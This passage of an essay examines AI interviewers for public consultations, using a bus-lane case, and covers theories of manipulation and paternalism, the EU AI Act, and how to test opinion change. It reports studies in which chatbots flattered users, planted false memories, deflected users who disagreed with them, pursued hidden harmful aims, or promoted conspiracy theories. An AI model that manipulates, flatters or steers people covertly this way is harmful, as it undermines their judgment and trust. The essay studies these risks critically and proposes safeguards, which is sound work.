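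All of these experiments concerned national controversies, on which many people know their party's position before anyone asks for their reasons. Rosa and Henrik have no party line to follow on the bus lane. They might change their minds more easily than people do about immigration, or they might hold their opinions more firmly because they know the street and have to live with the result.

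## When a question manipulates

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it. If the council's AI interviewer tells Rosa about the reserved bays and she drops her objection, it has persuaded her. But if it keeps asking about stranded bus passengers until she gives in, it has manipulated her, even if her rating of the lane changes no more than it would have in the first case. The size of the change therefore can't show whether she was manipulated.

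### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

Philosophers do not agree on a theory of manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most theories into three groups.

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Their definition fits a slanted question well, but it leaves out a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone, which most people would still call manipulative.

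Other philosophers think manipulation is trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, or a preoccupation with something that hardly matters. This view explains what Iago does to Othello, but it is harder to apply to nagging, which needn't trick anyone.

Theories of the last kind treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. An interviewer that asked Rosa about the bus passengers for the fifth time would also be pressuring her.

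The definition above covers hidden influence, which can bypass a person's judgment, as well as trickery and pressure, which exploit it. The definition is vague in borderline cases, and some philosophers doubt that any precise definition would work. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to identify what seems troubling about an influence and ask whether it really is a problem.

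Persuasion offers people considerations they can assess for themselves. It may appeal to feelings as well as facts. Asking Henrik to imagine being Rosa's mother could help him understand what she would lose because of the lane.

Framing is harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, so some people argue that the framing can't be manipulative. Noggle disagrees. A man on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into people, he argues, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job off the train. Similarly, an AI interviewer has to word its questions somehow, but its designers shouldn't choose a wording because it will produce a particular answer.

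The interviewer does not manipulate Rosa if it gives her a false belief through an honest error, for example because the traffic study was wrong and the lane would save one minute instead of four.

### Can a question manipulate if it asserts nothing?

A question can take a claim for granted without asserting it. "How will your mother manage when the road closes?" presupposes that the road will close. If the person asking believes the road will stay open, the question is misleading, but it isn't a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a liar to assert something they believe to be false. Viebahn's *Lying with Presuppositions* discusses this definition.

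The philosopher Andreas Stokke argues that such questions can be misleading but can't be lies. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers do judge a question to be a lie if the asker believes its presupposition is false and wants to convey it anyway. The council needn't settle this dispute, because manipulation doesn't require a lie. A question can direct Rosa's attention or put pressure on her without presupposing anything false.

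### Six ways to steer with questions

Presuppositions can even change what people remember seeing. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three-quarters of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One asked about a security camera at the spot where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had come on foot. The table shows how many of the five false details people went on to remember, on average:

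| Questioning after the video | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| Written survey | 22% | 29% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbot that agreed with people's answers | 36% | 37% |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people detectably more than the survey did, so the chat format probably mattered less than the last chatbot's agreement with wrong answers. When someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, that chatbot told them they were right, added more false details and praised their attention. Chan and colleagues planted the errors on purpose, and they tested memories of a robbery rather than opinions about a bus lane. But an interviewer that asked Rosa how she felt about losing "the last parking on the street" could leave her believing that it was the last.

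An interviewer can also steer by choosing which concern to follow up. Suppose Rosa mentions parking, her mother's independence, the cost, the noise and the look of the street, and there is time to follow up only one. If the interviewer picks the noise, Rosa will spend ten minutes developing what may be her weakest objection, and the council will read that she opposes the lane because of the noise. Aoyama, who built the software for the meeting in Ota City, points out that an AI makes thousands of such editorial choices in a session without anyone seeing them. The interviewer could avoid making this choice for Rosa by asking which concern matters most to her.

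The order of questions can also change people's answers. In a 1948 survey reported by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, about 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States when that question came first. About 73% said so when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. The earlier question had probably reminded people of a principle of fairness, which they then applied. That looks more like better reasoning than manipulation. But a designer who tried several orders and kept the one that won the most support for the lane would be manipulating people.

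People can't tell from their own interviews whether an interviewer is challenging only one side. Suppose 1,000 residents are evenly split over a proposed lane, and one in ten changes sides on hearing a good objection. If the interviewer challenges everyone, 50 people move each way and the split stays even. If it challenges only the opponents, 50 of them switch and the lane wins by 550 to 450. Each opponent's interview is reasonable on its own, so the bias shows up only when somebody compares the opponents' interviews with the supporters'.

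Language models may find it easier to agree flatteringly, which AI researchers call sycophancy, than to challenge someone. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI assistants talk to simulated users about 38 topics. The assistants sided with whichever view the user held at a median rate of 50% when users asked for their opinion, and 79% when users argued their case without asking for one. No people took part, so these figures don't show how agreement affects people's beliefs. But if Rosa says that the lane is a favour to the mayor's friends, and the interviewer tells her she has noticed something important, she may leave more suspicious than she arrived.

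A summary can attribute the system's words to a person. After a short exchange, an early version of Aoyama's software would tell people what they meant and offer them a proposal it had drafted. Users loved it, but he came to think it was wrong because the software could replace a person's framing of the problem with its own. He calls this "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). The users' enthusiasm isn't reassuring, because people readily approve a chatbot's account of their answers and defend answers they never gave.

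### Steering that nobody intended

Suppose the council tries several versions of its interviewer and keeps the one residents rate highest, which turns out to agree with everybody. Nobody intended it to flatter residents, so it is unclear whether it is manipulating them.

Noggle discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out different designs for a website and keeps whichever sells most. One could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. One could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes instead that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to that person.

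If manipulation is defined only by how the influence works, the flattering interviewer plausibly manipulates residents. If they become surer of their opinions because they enjoy the praise, the interviewer is exploiting their judgment, whatever the council intended. The definition works badly when the figure for the time saved is wrong. A lie about the four minutes would affect Rosa's judgment in exactly the same way as an honest mistake, but only the lie seems manipulative.

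Klenk's idea accounts for both cases. Someone who lies about the figure doesn't care whether it gives Rosa a real reason, while someone who makes an honest mistake does. A council that chooses an interviewer by its ratings alone is careless in Klenk's sense, and has even less excuse if it learns about the flattery and changes nothing.

Unintended steering also appeared in an experiment with 616 people in the UK, reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). Most participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own opinions. Before and afterwards, participants rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). The researchers told the model to hold one of these views or gave it no view, and never told it to persuade anyone.

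Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned view, the model still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This need not be manipulation, since the model introduced facts or examples in 73% of those conversations and people could weigh them. But nobody had planned for the conversation to lean one way or warned people that it might.

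The model's handling of disagreement is more worrying. When it held that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of 92% of the people who agreed with it but only 25% of those who disagreed. When it didn't engage, it tended to deflect. People rated it about equally persuasive whichever view it held, although it had changed their opinions by very different amounts, so they could not have judged its influence by how convincing it seemed.

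Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion, which seems to conflict with the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues. However, 87 to 98% of the conversations in each of Frantzi's conditions were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. Chan and colleagues assigned the agreeable chatbot at random, so their evidence that agreement matters is stronger, though it concerns false memories rather than opinions. Frantzi and colleagues also tested only one topic, feminism, and one model, which is no longer in use. A council's AI interviewer with instructions to ask neutral questions might show less bias.

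### Conversations with hidden aims

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o hidden aims in some conversations with their 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. They rated it again after five to ten exchanges with the model. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim that could harm them, such as serving a commercial interest. For others, it had a hidden aim to help them or no hidden aim.

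Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts changes in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. Better evidence is that harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief. If 30% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

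An AI with a hidden aim may manipulate people without any special tactics. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. An AI with a covert incentive moved people towards harmful options almost as effectively as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. If the mayor secretly told the interviewer to build support for the lane, forbidding guilt trips might do little to protect Rosa.

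### Using people's reasons to persuade them

An interviewer that learns why Rosa opposes the lane can use her reasons to argue with her. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

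Follow-up experiments in 2025 suggested that the effect came mostly from the facts the model presented. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence. It was about as strong when people thought a human expert was answering them.

The same technique can also spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, January 2026) found that GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them.

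Tone can also matter. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist who works with Patrick Liu, describes experiments in which a language model wrote arguments against whatever each person had said they cared about. Mild arguments made people less certain of their views, while vitriolic ones made their views more extreme.

In the 2024 experiment, the AI disputed people's reasons openly, with evidence they could look up. Someone could also use such reasons covertly. Suppose the council passes Rosa's interview to the mayor's campaign. Two weeks later, she gets a leaflet with a picture of an 84-year-old stepping onto a bus right outside her flat. The leaflet may be entirely true and may even address Rosa's real concern. But she doesn't know that the campaign chose the picture because of what she told the interviewer, so she can't take that into account when deciding how much weight to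 give the leaflet.

The philosopher Alan Strudler thinks it is manipulative to change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. The council could therefore ask whether the leaflet would still persuade Rosa if she knew who had sent it and how they had found out about her mother. The conversations about conspiracy theories would probably pass this test, since people could see that the AI was arguing with them. But an influence can pass and still be unacceptable, as when a model openly promotes a false theory.

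### Safeguards and their limits

Aoyama now relies on two safeguards. Anyone can inspect the rules his software uses to generate questions, and the AI may question and challenge people but may not write their final position.

If the rules were published, anyone could see an instruction to challenge only the lane's opponents. Aoyama admits that publishing them wouldn't reveal a bias nobody wrote down, and models such as the Ohio State interviewer don't always follow their rules.

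The council could also publish transcripts, but searching them for manipulative language may not show how much the interviewer influenced people. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The council would have to measure people's opinions to find out whether its interviewer changes them.

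Making people write their own conclusions protects them from having software put words in their mouths, but it is hardest on people who struggle with writing, who have much to gain from an interviewer's help. It is also hard to separate asking a question from drafting the answer. In one of Aoyama's sample questions, the software suggests that a person's real worry is whether free school lunches have become worse, not what they cost, and asks if that is right. Someone who says yes has accepted the software's wording, even though it only asked a question. Aoyama maintains that the software only helps people arrive at such views. The council could let Rosa write or dictate one sentence before she sees a summary, and keep both in her record.

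Balanced probing means challenging supporters and opponents equally. The council could test this with pairs of simulated residents who differ only in which side they take. But even if both sides get the same number of challenges, the challenges may not be equally strong. In the experiment on feminism, the model offered evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued one side and 88% when it argued the other. The council could write the main objections itself, but it would then have to decide which ones to include, which is difficult when residents have five concerns that don't divide neatly into two sides.

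The council should also tell Rosa beforehand who runs the interview, who will see her answers and whether the AI will argue with her. She could then refuse, or keep her mother's health to herself. Disclosure protects her less from pressure, which people can feel even when they know its purpose. She also can't learn from it how far a particular conversation has changed her opinion.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

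Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of manipulation. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, stresses that the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) are cumulative. A practice breaks this ban only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
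3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines allow a system's use of manipulative or deceptive techniques to count as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive even if no human intended to deceive. An interviewer that flatters people by accident is therefore not automatically exempt.

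Most biased questioning would probably fall outside the ban because of the last two conditions. A leading question that makes Rosa rate the lane 4 instead of 3 distorts her answer but hardly causes significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the term covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. A slanted consultation with millions of people would be harder to dismiss than Rosa's interview, but a regulator would still have to identify the harm.

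DLA Piper notes that the guidelines also distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but involves explaining the system's objectives. Telling people the interviewer's purpose would therefore help the council legally as well as ethically.

A chatbot could plausibly break the ban by using deceptive questions to lead lonely people into ruinous investments. So could a police chatbot that plants a false memory in a witness that sends the wrong person to prison, because the ban also covers harm to people other than the witness. Fines under Chapter II of the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

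A practice that Article 5 does not prohibit can still be illegal. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, other EU law continues to apply, including data protection law. If the council gave Rosa's account of her mother's health to the mayor's campaign, data protection law would probably be a stronger ground for a complaint than Article 5.

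## When asking for reasons is paternalistic

Suppose the council's interviewer is honest and challenges both sides equally, but Rosa has to talk to it before she can comment on the bus lane, because the council thinks some reflection will do her good. Requiring the interview is paternalistic, but it doesn't manipulate her, since the council says openly what it is doing and she can judge every consideration for herself. A mayor who secretly slants the questions to win support for his lane is manipulating residents, but he isn't being paternalistic, because he does it for his own benefit.

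Paternalism is interfering with people's choices or thinking, without their consent, for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact analysis. Someone acts paternalistically towards Rosa by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. they do it without her consent; and
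3. they do it only because they believe it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

If the council made the interview compulsory only to learn what residents know about the street, the requirement wouldn't meet the third condition. It might be an unfair demand on Rosa's time, but it wouldn't be paternalistic. A real council would probably have both motives, and Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in that condition is too strict.

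### Interfering with someone's inquiry

Epistemic paternalism aims to improve people's beliefs. Alvin Goldman described it in 1991 as protecting people from their own errors in a way that leaves them less room to use their own judgment. In a standard example, a judge hides a defendant's criminal record from the jury so that it won't bias them. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* sets out three conditions for epistemic paternalism that the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed in 2013. The practice interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to make them epistemically better off, for instance by giving them more true beliefs.

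On this definition, it doesn't matter whether Rosa would have agreed if somebody had asked her. It also doesn't matter whether her beliefs improve, because the last condition is about purpose.

Telling people things can interfere with their inquiry as much as hiding things from them. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* gives the example of doctors who tell patients about a condition they would rather not know about. An interviewer that insists on telling Rosa about older bus passengers could interfere with her inquiry in the same way, even if everything it tells her is true.

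Bullock also asks why better beliefs would justify interfering with anyone. If they matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, which sometimes means keeping people ignorant, as when a placebo works only if the patient doesn't know what it is. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, it's hard to see why that should outweigh a competent adult's wish to be left alone. The council has the same problem if it says the interview is for Rosa's benefit, since she might be happier not thinking about the lane at all.

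### The designer's argument

Someone who builds an interviewer to improve people's opinions could argue as follows:

1. People's first answers are often poorly considered.
2. Questioning improves them.
3. So the system may question people who haven't asked for it.
4. So the considered answer should count in place of the first.

The first step is fairly safe because it is qualified by "often". Rosa, for example, hadn't thought of the reserved bays until the interviewer asked. One could object that a short answer like "Against. Parking." may rest on years of experience and reflect more thought than a fluent paragraph by someone who read the plan yesterday. The designer can accept this and reply that follow-up questions are a good way to find out which answers were thought through.

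The second step is harder to defend, because a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. The women who analysed their reasons for liking posters ended up less satisfied with the ones they chose. The designer could narrow the claim to correcting mistakes about facts and means. Dworkin calls it weak paternalism to interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends, and strong paternalism to interfere with the ends themselves. Telling Rosa that the council has already promised the bays helps her get what she wants, whereas questioning her until she cares less about her mother's parking changes what she wants. The narrower claim is more plausible, but many of an interviewer's questions, such as those about trade-offs, concern what people care about.

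Even if questioning improves people's opinions, they may not want it. Sunstein (2017) points out in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that people sometimes prefer not to choose. They may be busy, lack expertise or find the decision painful, and forcing them to choose for their own good overrides that preference. Rosa could have similar reasons for not wanting to discuss her mother's health with a chatbot.

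The designer could reply with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him cross if he does. By analogy, the interviewer could ask Rosa whether she has heard about the promised bays and then let her continue her comment. It's much less clear that the example supports ten minutes of questions.

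Ahlstrom-Vij's own test for justified epistemic paternalism is also strict. The evidence must make it highly likely that everyone is or will be better off than under the alternatives, and other considerations, such as people's welfare, must not count against the interference. Compulsory questioning doesn't currently pass, because experiments have produced conflicting results even on the direction in which questions move opinions, and an average benefit would not show that everyone gains.

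The last step doesn't follow from the others, because a second answer can be better than the first without giving anyone the right to replace the first with it. In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) replies that people's real preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. He imagines someone who supports cutting immigration because they falsely believe it will help the economy. Once they learn the truth, they could reasonably say that the policy was never what they wanted. He adds that they would regret their own choice in a way they wouldn't regret a stranger's, because they had acted against their own preferences.

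This is plausible for a clear factual mistake, but the person in the example has learned the facts and says that their first choice was wrong. If Rosa reads about the bays and tells the council to use her new answer, the council should use it, and doing so isn't paternalistic. If she hasn't told it to, the council is guessing what she would want. The argument is also weaker when a person changes their priorities, because they may change them back and regret the second answer instead.

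### From an optional tool to an inferred opinion

How far the designer's argument can justify a system depends largely on whether people asked for it, whether they can leave, and what happens to their first answer:

| System | Did people ask for it? | Can they leave? | What happens to the first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool they choose to open | Yes | Yes | It stands unless they change it |
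| A chatbot before a consultation form | No | Yes, if they can skip it | They may never write it down |
| A required interview before voting | No | Only by giving up their vote | They can still vote that way |
| Votes weighted by the quality of reasons | No | No, since giving no reasons costs them influence | It may count for less |
| A system that acts on inferred reflection | No | No | The inferred answer replaces it |

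CONSIDER, the prototype by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, is a tool of the first kind. After users argue with a simulated opponent, it shows them where the two sides agreed and how strongly concerns such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured. Some users may find this presumptuous, but they chose to use the program and can close it. Ahlstrom-Vij's online tool estimates how a British voter would vote if fully informed. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019) recommends the estimate as one thing to consider. This isn't paternalistic either, because the voter asks for the estimate and can ignore it.

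A chatbot that appears before the consultation form is different, because Rosa came to leave a comment. If she can easily skip it, the chatbot is what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge, which predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. They describe nudging people for their own good as "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would be an equally good name, since a nudge like a warning label doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. On either view, the chatbot is fairly harmless as long as people can easily see how to skip it. Some people would skip it, since about a third of those offered OpenResearch's chatbot chose the ordinary survey.

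Rosa may not realise that the chatbot is meant to make her reconsider. The council should tell her, and this needn't make the questions less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. Better still, the council could let Rosa write her comment first, offer the questions afterwards and keep both versions.

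If Rosa must do the interview before she can vote, she can avoid it only by not voting. Sunstein also separates cases by whether people can opt out. He considers asking people to choose a libertarian form of paternalism if they can accept a default instead, and a nonlibertarian one if they can't. The council could reply that it requires the interview because Rosa's vote affects everyone on the road, not for her own good. That would answer the charge of paternalism, but the council would still have to explain why people who are busy, distrust AI or find interviews difficult should have a harder time casting the same vote. In the compulsory interview's favour, Rosa can still vote as she had intended.

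She loses that protection when the council weights votes by the quality of people's reasons. Suppose 60 residents oppose the lane and their reasons earn an average weight of 0.5, while 40 support it with an average weight of 0.8. The lane wins by 32 to 30. Mill made a similar proposal in 1861, to give educated people extra votes. The philosopher David Estlund objects that educated people may share biases that come from being wealthy, white or privileged. He doesn't have to prove that they do, because on his view a political arrangement is legitimate only if every objection to it is unreasonable, and this objection isn't. Jason Brennan, who would restrict voting to people who can show that they are competent, replies that citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions by incompetent people, but he concedes that his proposal fails Estlund's test.

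Consent doesn't solve the problem of unequal weights, because Rosa could agree to a lower weight for her own vote but couldn't consent on Henrik's behalf. The moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built is less objectionable, since it ranks values instead of people. Unequal weights are mainly a problem of fairness between citizens, and would be even if the council weren't trying to improve anyone.

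Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy goes furthest. Interviewers would ask everyone about their political preferences and background, and test their political knowledge. A statistical model would then estimate what each person would prefer if they had the same background but a perfect test score. The average of these estimates would decide the election. When he tried this on a 2017 survey of 2,194 people in the UK, which had six knowledge questions, support for remaining in the EU rose from 49.4% to an estimated 54.5%. The estimate was 55.7% when he left out party identity and union membership, and 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarianism.

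Remain wins in all three versions, but in a closer contest the choice of variables could decide the result. A reader of the Cardiff article calls this "conceptual gerrymandering", because someone could try thousands of models and keep the one with the result they want. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models, which would help, though people would still have to agree on which are reasonable.

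Ahlstrom-Vij answers the charge of paternalism by pointing out that voting affects other people, so the usual objections to protecting people from themselves are much weaker. That seems right, but the larger problem is that nobody in the system has to learn anything. In his argument from regret, a person discovers a mistake and disowns the earlier choice. The model infers the regret without anyone discovering a mistake. If Rosa reads its estimate and says that it isn't what she wants, her answer changes nothing. The model also has data on her age, income and party, but not on how far her mother can walk. Ahlstrom-Vij calls the proposal radical, controversial and incomplete, and argues only that it deserves further investigation.

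### Would people defer to idealized reflection?

People might accept a system like this if they trusted the reflection. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of roughly 1,000 online workers in the United States about moral questions and ways to settle them. Respondents disagreed sharply about abortion, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief within ten years.

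Participants then rated seven descriptions of a good social policy, such as one that comes from a democratically elected government, from a debate between well-intentioned experts or from "thinking really long about the issue". They did this first with no particular society in mind, then while imagining a future society in which everyone is smarter than the smartest people today, considers all perspectives and wants the best solution. Finally, the researchers told them to assume that the process had reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion. Agreement fell, but even on abortion it stayed positive on average for every process except relying on friends and family.

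This is a surprising amount of deference, though the respondents weren't a representative sample and nobody had to give anything up. Most expected these processes to reach conclusions a bit closer to their own views, so they may not have seriously considered the opposite result. Someone can also agree that a process would produce good policy without agreeing to let it overrule them.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe followed this up with tougher questions. Rewording the answer options made little difference, but agreement fell when the decision-makers held opposing moral or political views, or when the question included a reminder that humans have flaws. Agreement was much lower when benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of benevolent humans. The researchers compared the answers about AIs with answers from the first survey, so differences between the two samples could explain part of this gap,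 but probably not all of it.

A sequel with the same main title, *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* (March 2023), surveyed another 1,000 Americans on how an AI assistant, government adviser or robot should get its instructions. One option was to do what the AI believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it", which is close to acting on inferred reflection. Respondents generally preferred options that involved reflection. The most popular option was for the AI to consider many outcomes and choose the best one for society, and the least popular was to let the company decide. Respondents had to imagine an AI that was extremely wise and very good at following the intent of its instructions, rather than one a council could buy.

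Results like these would justify a council offering residents a reflective process or running a trial, but they can't replace residents' consent. Rosa didn't take part, and an average doesn't show the people who said no, whom a compulsory system would override. The respondents also agreed to an ideal process, while the council would be using a language model that can misread a summary or favor one side. To get permission to replace people's first answers with their considered ones, the council could describe the actual system, explain how the town could get rid of it, and hold an ordinary vote.

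## How to test whether a change of opinion was for the better

Before the council uses the answers people give after an interview, it should find out whether the interview changed their opinions and whether any change was an improvement. A randomized experiment can show whether the interview changed opinions, but people who apply different reasonable standards can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same change was an improvement.

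### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the council randomly assigns residents to five groups, which rate the bus lane from 0 to 10 after different activities. The averages in this table are invented:

| Activity | Average rating afterwards | What a comparison with the AI interview isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | The whole interview, including the novelty of talking to a chatbot |
| A chat with an AI about pets | 5.0 | Talking about the lane |
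| The same main questions on paper | 5.3 | Getting replies and follow-up questions |
| An interview with a person | 5.5 | Having an AI ask the questions |
| An interview with the AI | 5.5 | |

The AI interview raises support by 0.5 points compared with doing nothing. The chat about pets has no effect, so novelty can't explain the increase. Answering the questions on paper accounts for 0.3 points, and the AI's follow-ups account for the other 0.2. A human interviewer has the same effect as the AI. If the council had compared the interview only with doing nothing, it might have blamed the AI for a change that comes mostly from thinking about the lane.

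Researchers have used versions of most of these comparisons. In an experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the control group spent five minutes debating with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. Li and colleagues used both an unrelated video and written questions. Writing is not neutral, however, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their essay tasks took too much mental effort to count as a trivial placebo. In the experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues, the control group recorded their own opinions. That comparison isolates what the AI added but would miss any change that comes from stating a view aloud.

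A comparison can isolate the effect of one difference only if the groups are otherwise treated the same. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people who talked to the AI before rating a policy also saw an extra sentence asking them to sum up their thoughts now that they had thought the issue through. That sentence could explain part of their greater support for letting undocumented immigrants stay.

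### Net and gross change

Suppose that after an interview 50 residents move up one point and 50 move down one. The average change is zero, so the council might conclude that nothing happened. But the average movement, ignoring direction, is one point. If person $i$'s rating changes by $\Delta_i$ and there are $n$ people, then

$$\text{net change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i=\frac{50\times 1+50\times(-1)}{100}=0$$

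$$\text{gross change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i|=\frac{50\times 1+50\times 1}{100}=1$$

The council needs only the net change to know whether the interviewer shifts the town's average, but it needs the gross change to know how much the interviewer affects individuals. It also matters who moved, because if the 50 who moved up already liked the lane and the 50 who moved down already disliked it, the town is more divided than before.

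In Li and colleagues' experiment, the average net change between the start and the end of the session was 0.34 points towards opposing facial recognition and 0.33 towards opposing the Medicaid work requirement, with no detectable shift on public broadcasting. The gross change, which counts movement in either direction, was 0.73 to 0.79 points, depending on the condition. Much of the movement therefore cancelled out in the net figures.

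Gross change can't be negative, so every careless or wavering answer inflates it. In the same experiment, even people who watched the unrelated video moved by 0.24 points, so only 0.18 of the chatbot group's 0.42 points are evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

### Anchoring, guessing and dropout

Measuring gross change requires a rating beforehand, which can affect the result. If Rosa has just rated the lane 2, she may stick to 2 to seem consistent. Li and colleagues asked only for people's position at the start, because further questions might have set them thinking too early, and Frantzi and colleagues hid their question between two unrelated ones. The council could also ask only a random half of each group beforehand. If the two halves give different ratings afterwards, the early question has probably influenced people. The council doesn't need early ratings to estimate the net change,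 since random groups should start out alike on average.

People may also guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were contributing diverse opinions for training AI, and explained the real purpose afterwards. A council that wants residents to trust its consultations shouldn't mislead them like this. It could instead say it is comparing ways of asking for opinions, without saying what it expects to find.

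Measuring what people do can also help, because people can easily give polite answers they don't mean. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, participants chose between a three-minute conversation with a real supporter of the other party and a three-minute exercise in thinking about death, and then had to do the one they chose.

Dropout can make the average opinion shift when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 80 residents rate the lane 5 and 20 rate it 0, for an average of 4. If ten of the residents who rated it 0 lose patience and quit, the average among the rest is 400/90, or about 4.4. The council should therefore compare dropout between groups and try to get a final rating from those who quit. Dropout seems to have been a minor problem in the main experiments. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people and ended up with 1,173 in complete groups, but the losses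 were similar in all three conditions. Only 10 of the 2,253 people who started Austin and colleagues' survey failed to finish, and all of them left before the interviews.

Finally, some changes of opinion fade. Walter found that the effects of a persuasive chatbot lasted a month, while *Beyond argumentation* reports mixed results for Socratic questions after the same interval. When the council questions participants again, it should also question the control group again, because a newspaper story about the lane could have changed opinions in both groups.

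### Accuracy and knowledge

Some opinions rest on a claim that can be checked, such as that the council has promised the reserved bays. If Rosa drops her objection after learning that the promise was made, her new opinion is better informed. But facts alone can't settle whether saving bus passengers four minutes matters more than a parking space, so greater accuracy can justify only part of most changes of opinion.

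A broader test is whether people learn more about the issue, as participants in deliberative polls often do. This requires a quiz, because people's own estimates of their knowledge can be misleading. For example, the people who wrote alone in Li and colleagues' experiment rated their understanding lower than the video group did, though they had presumably not forgotten anything. The quiz should also cover facts that support each side. Otherwise, an interviewer that told people about the time savings but not about the lorries that would have to unload elsewhere could raise scores while making people's view of the plan more one-sided.

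### The Deliberative Reason Index

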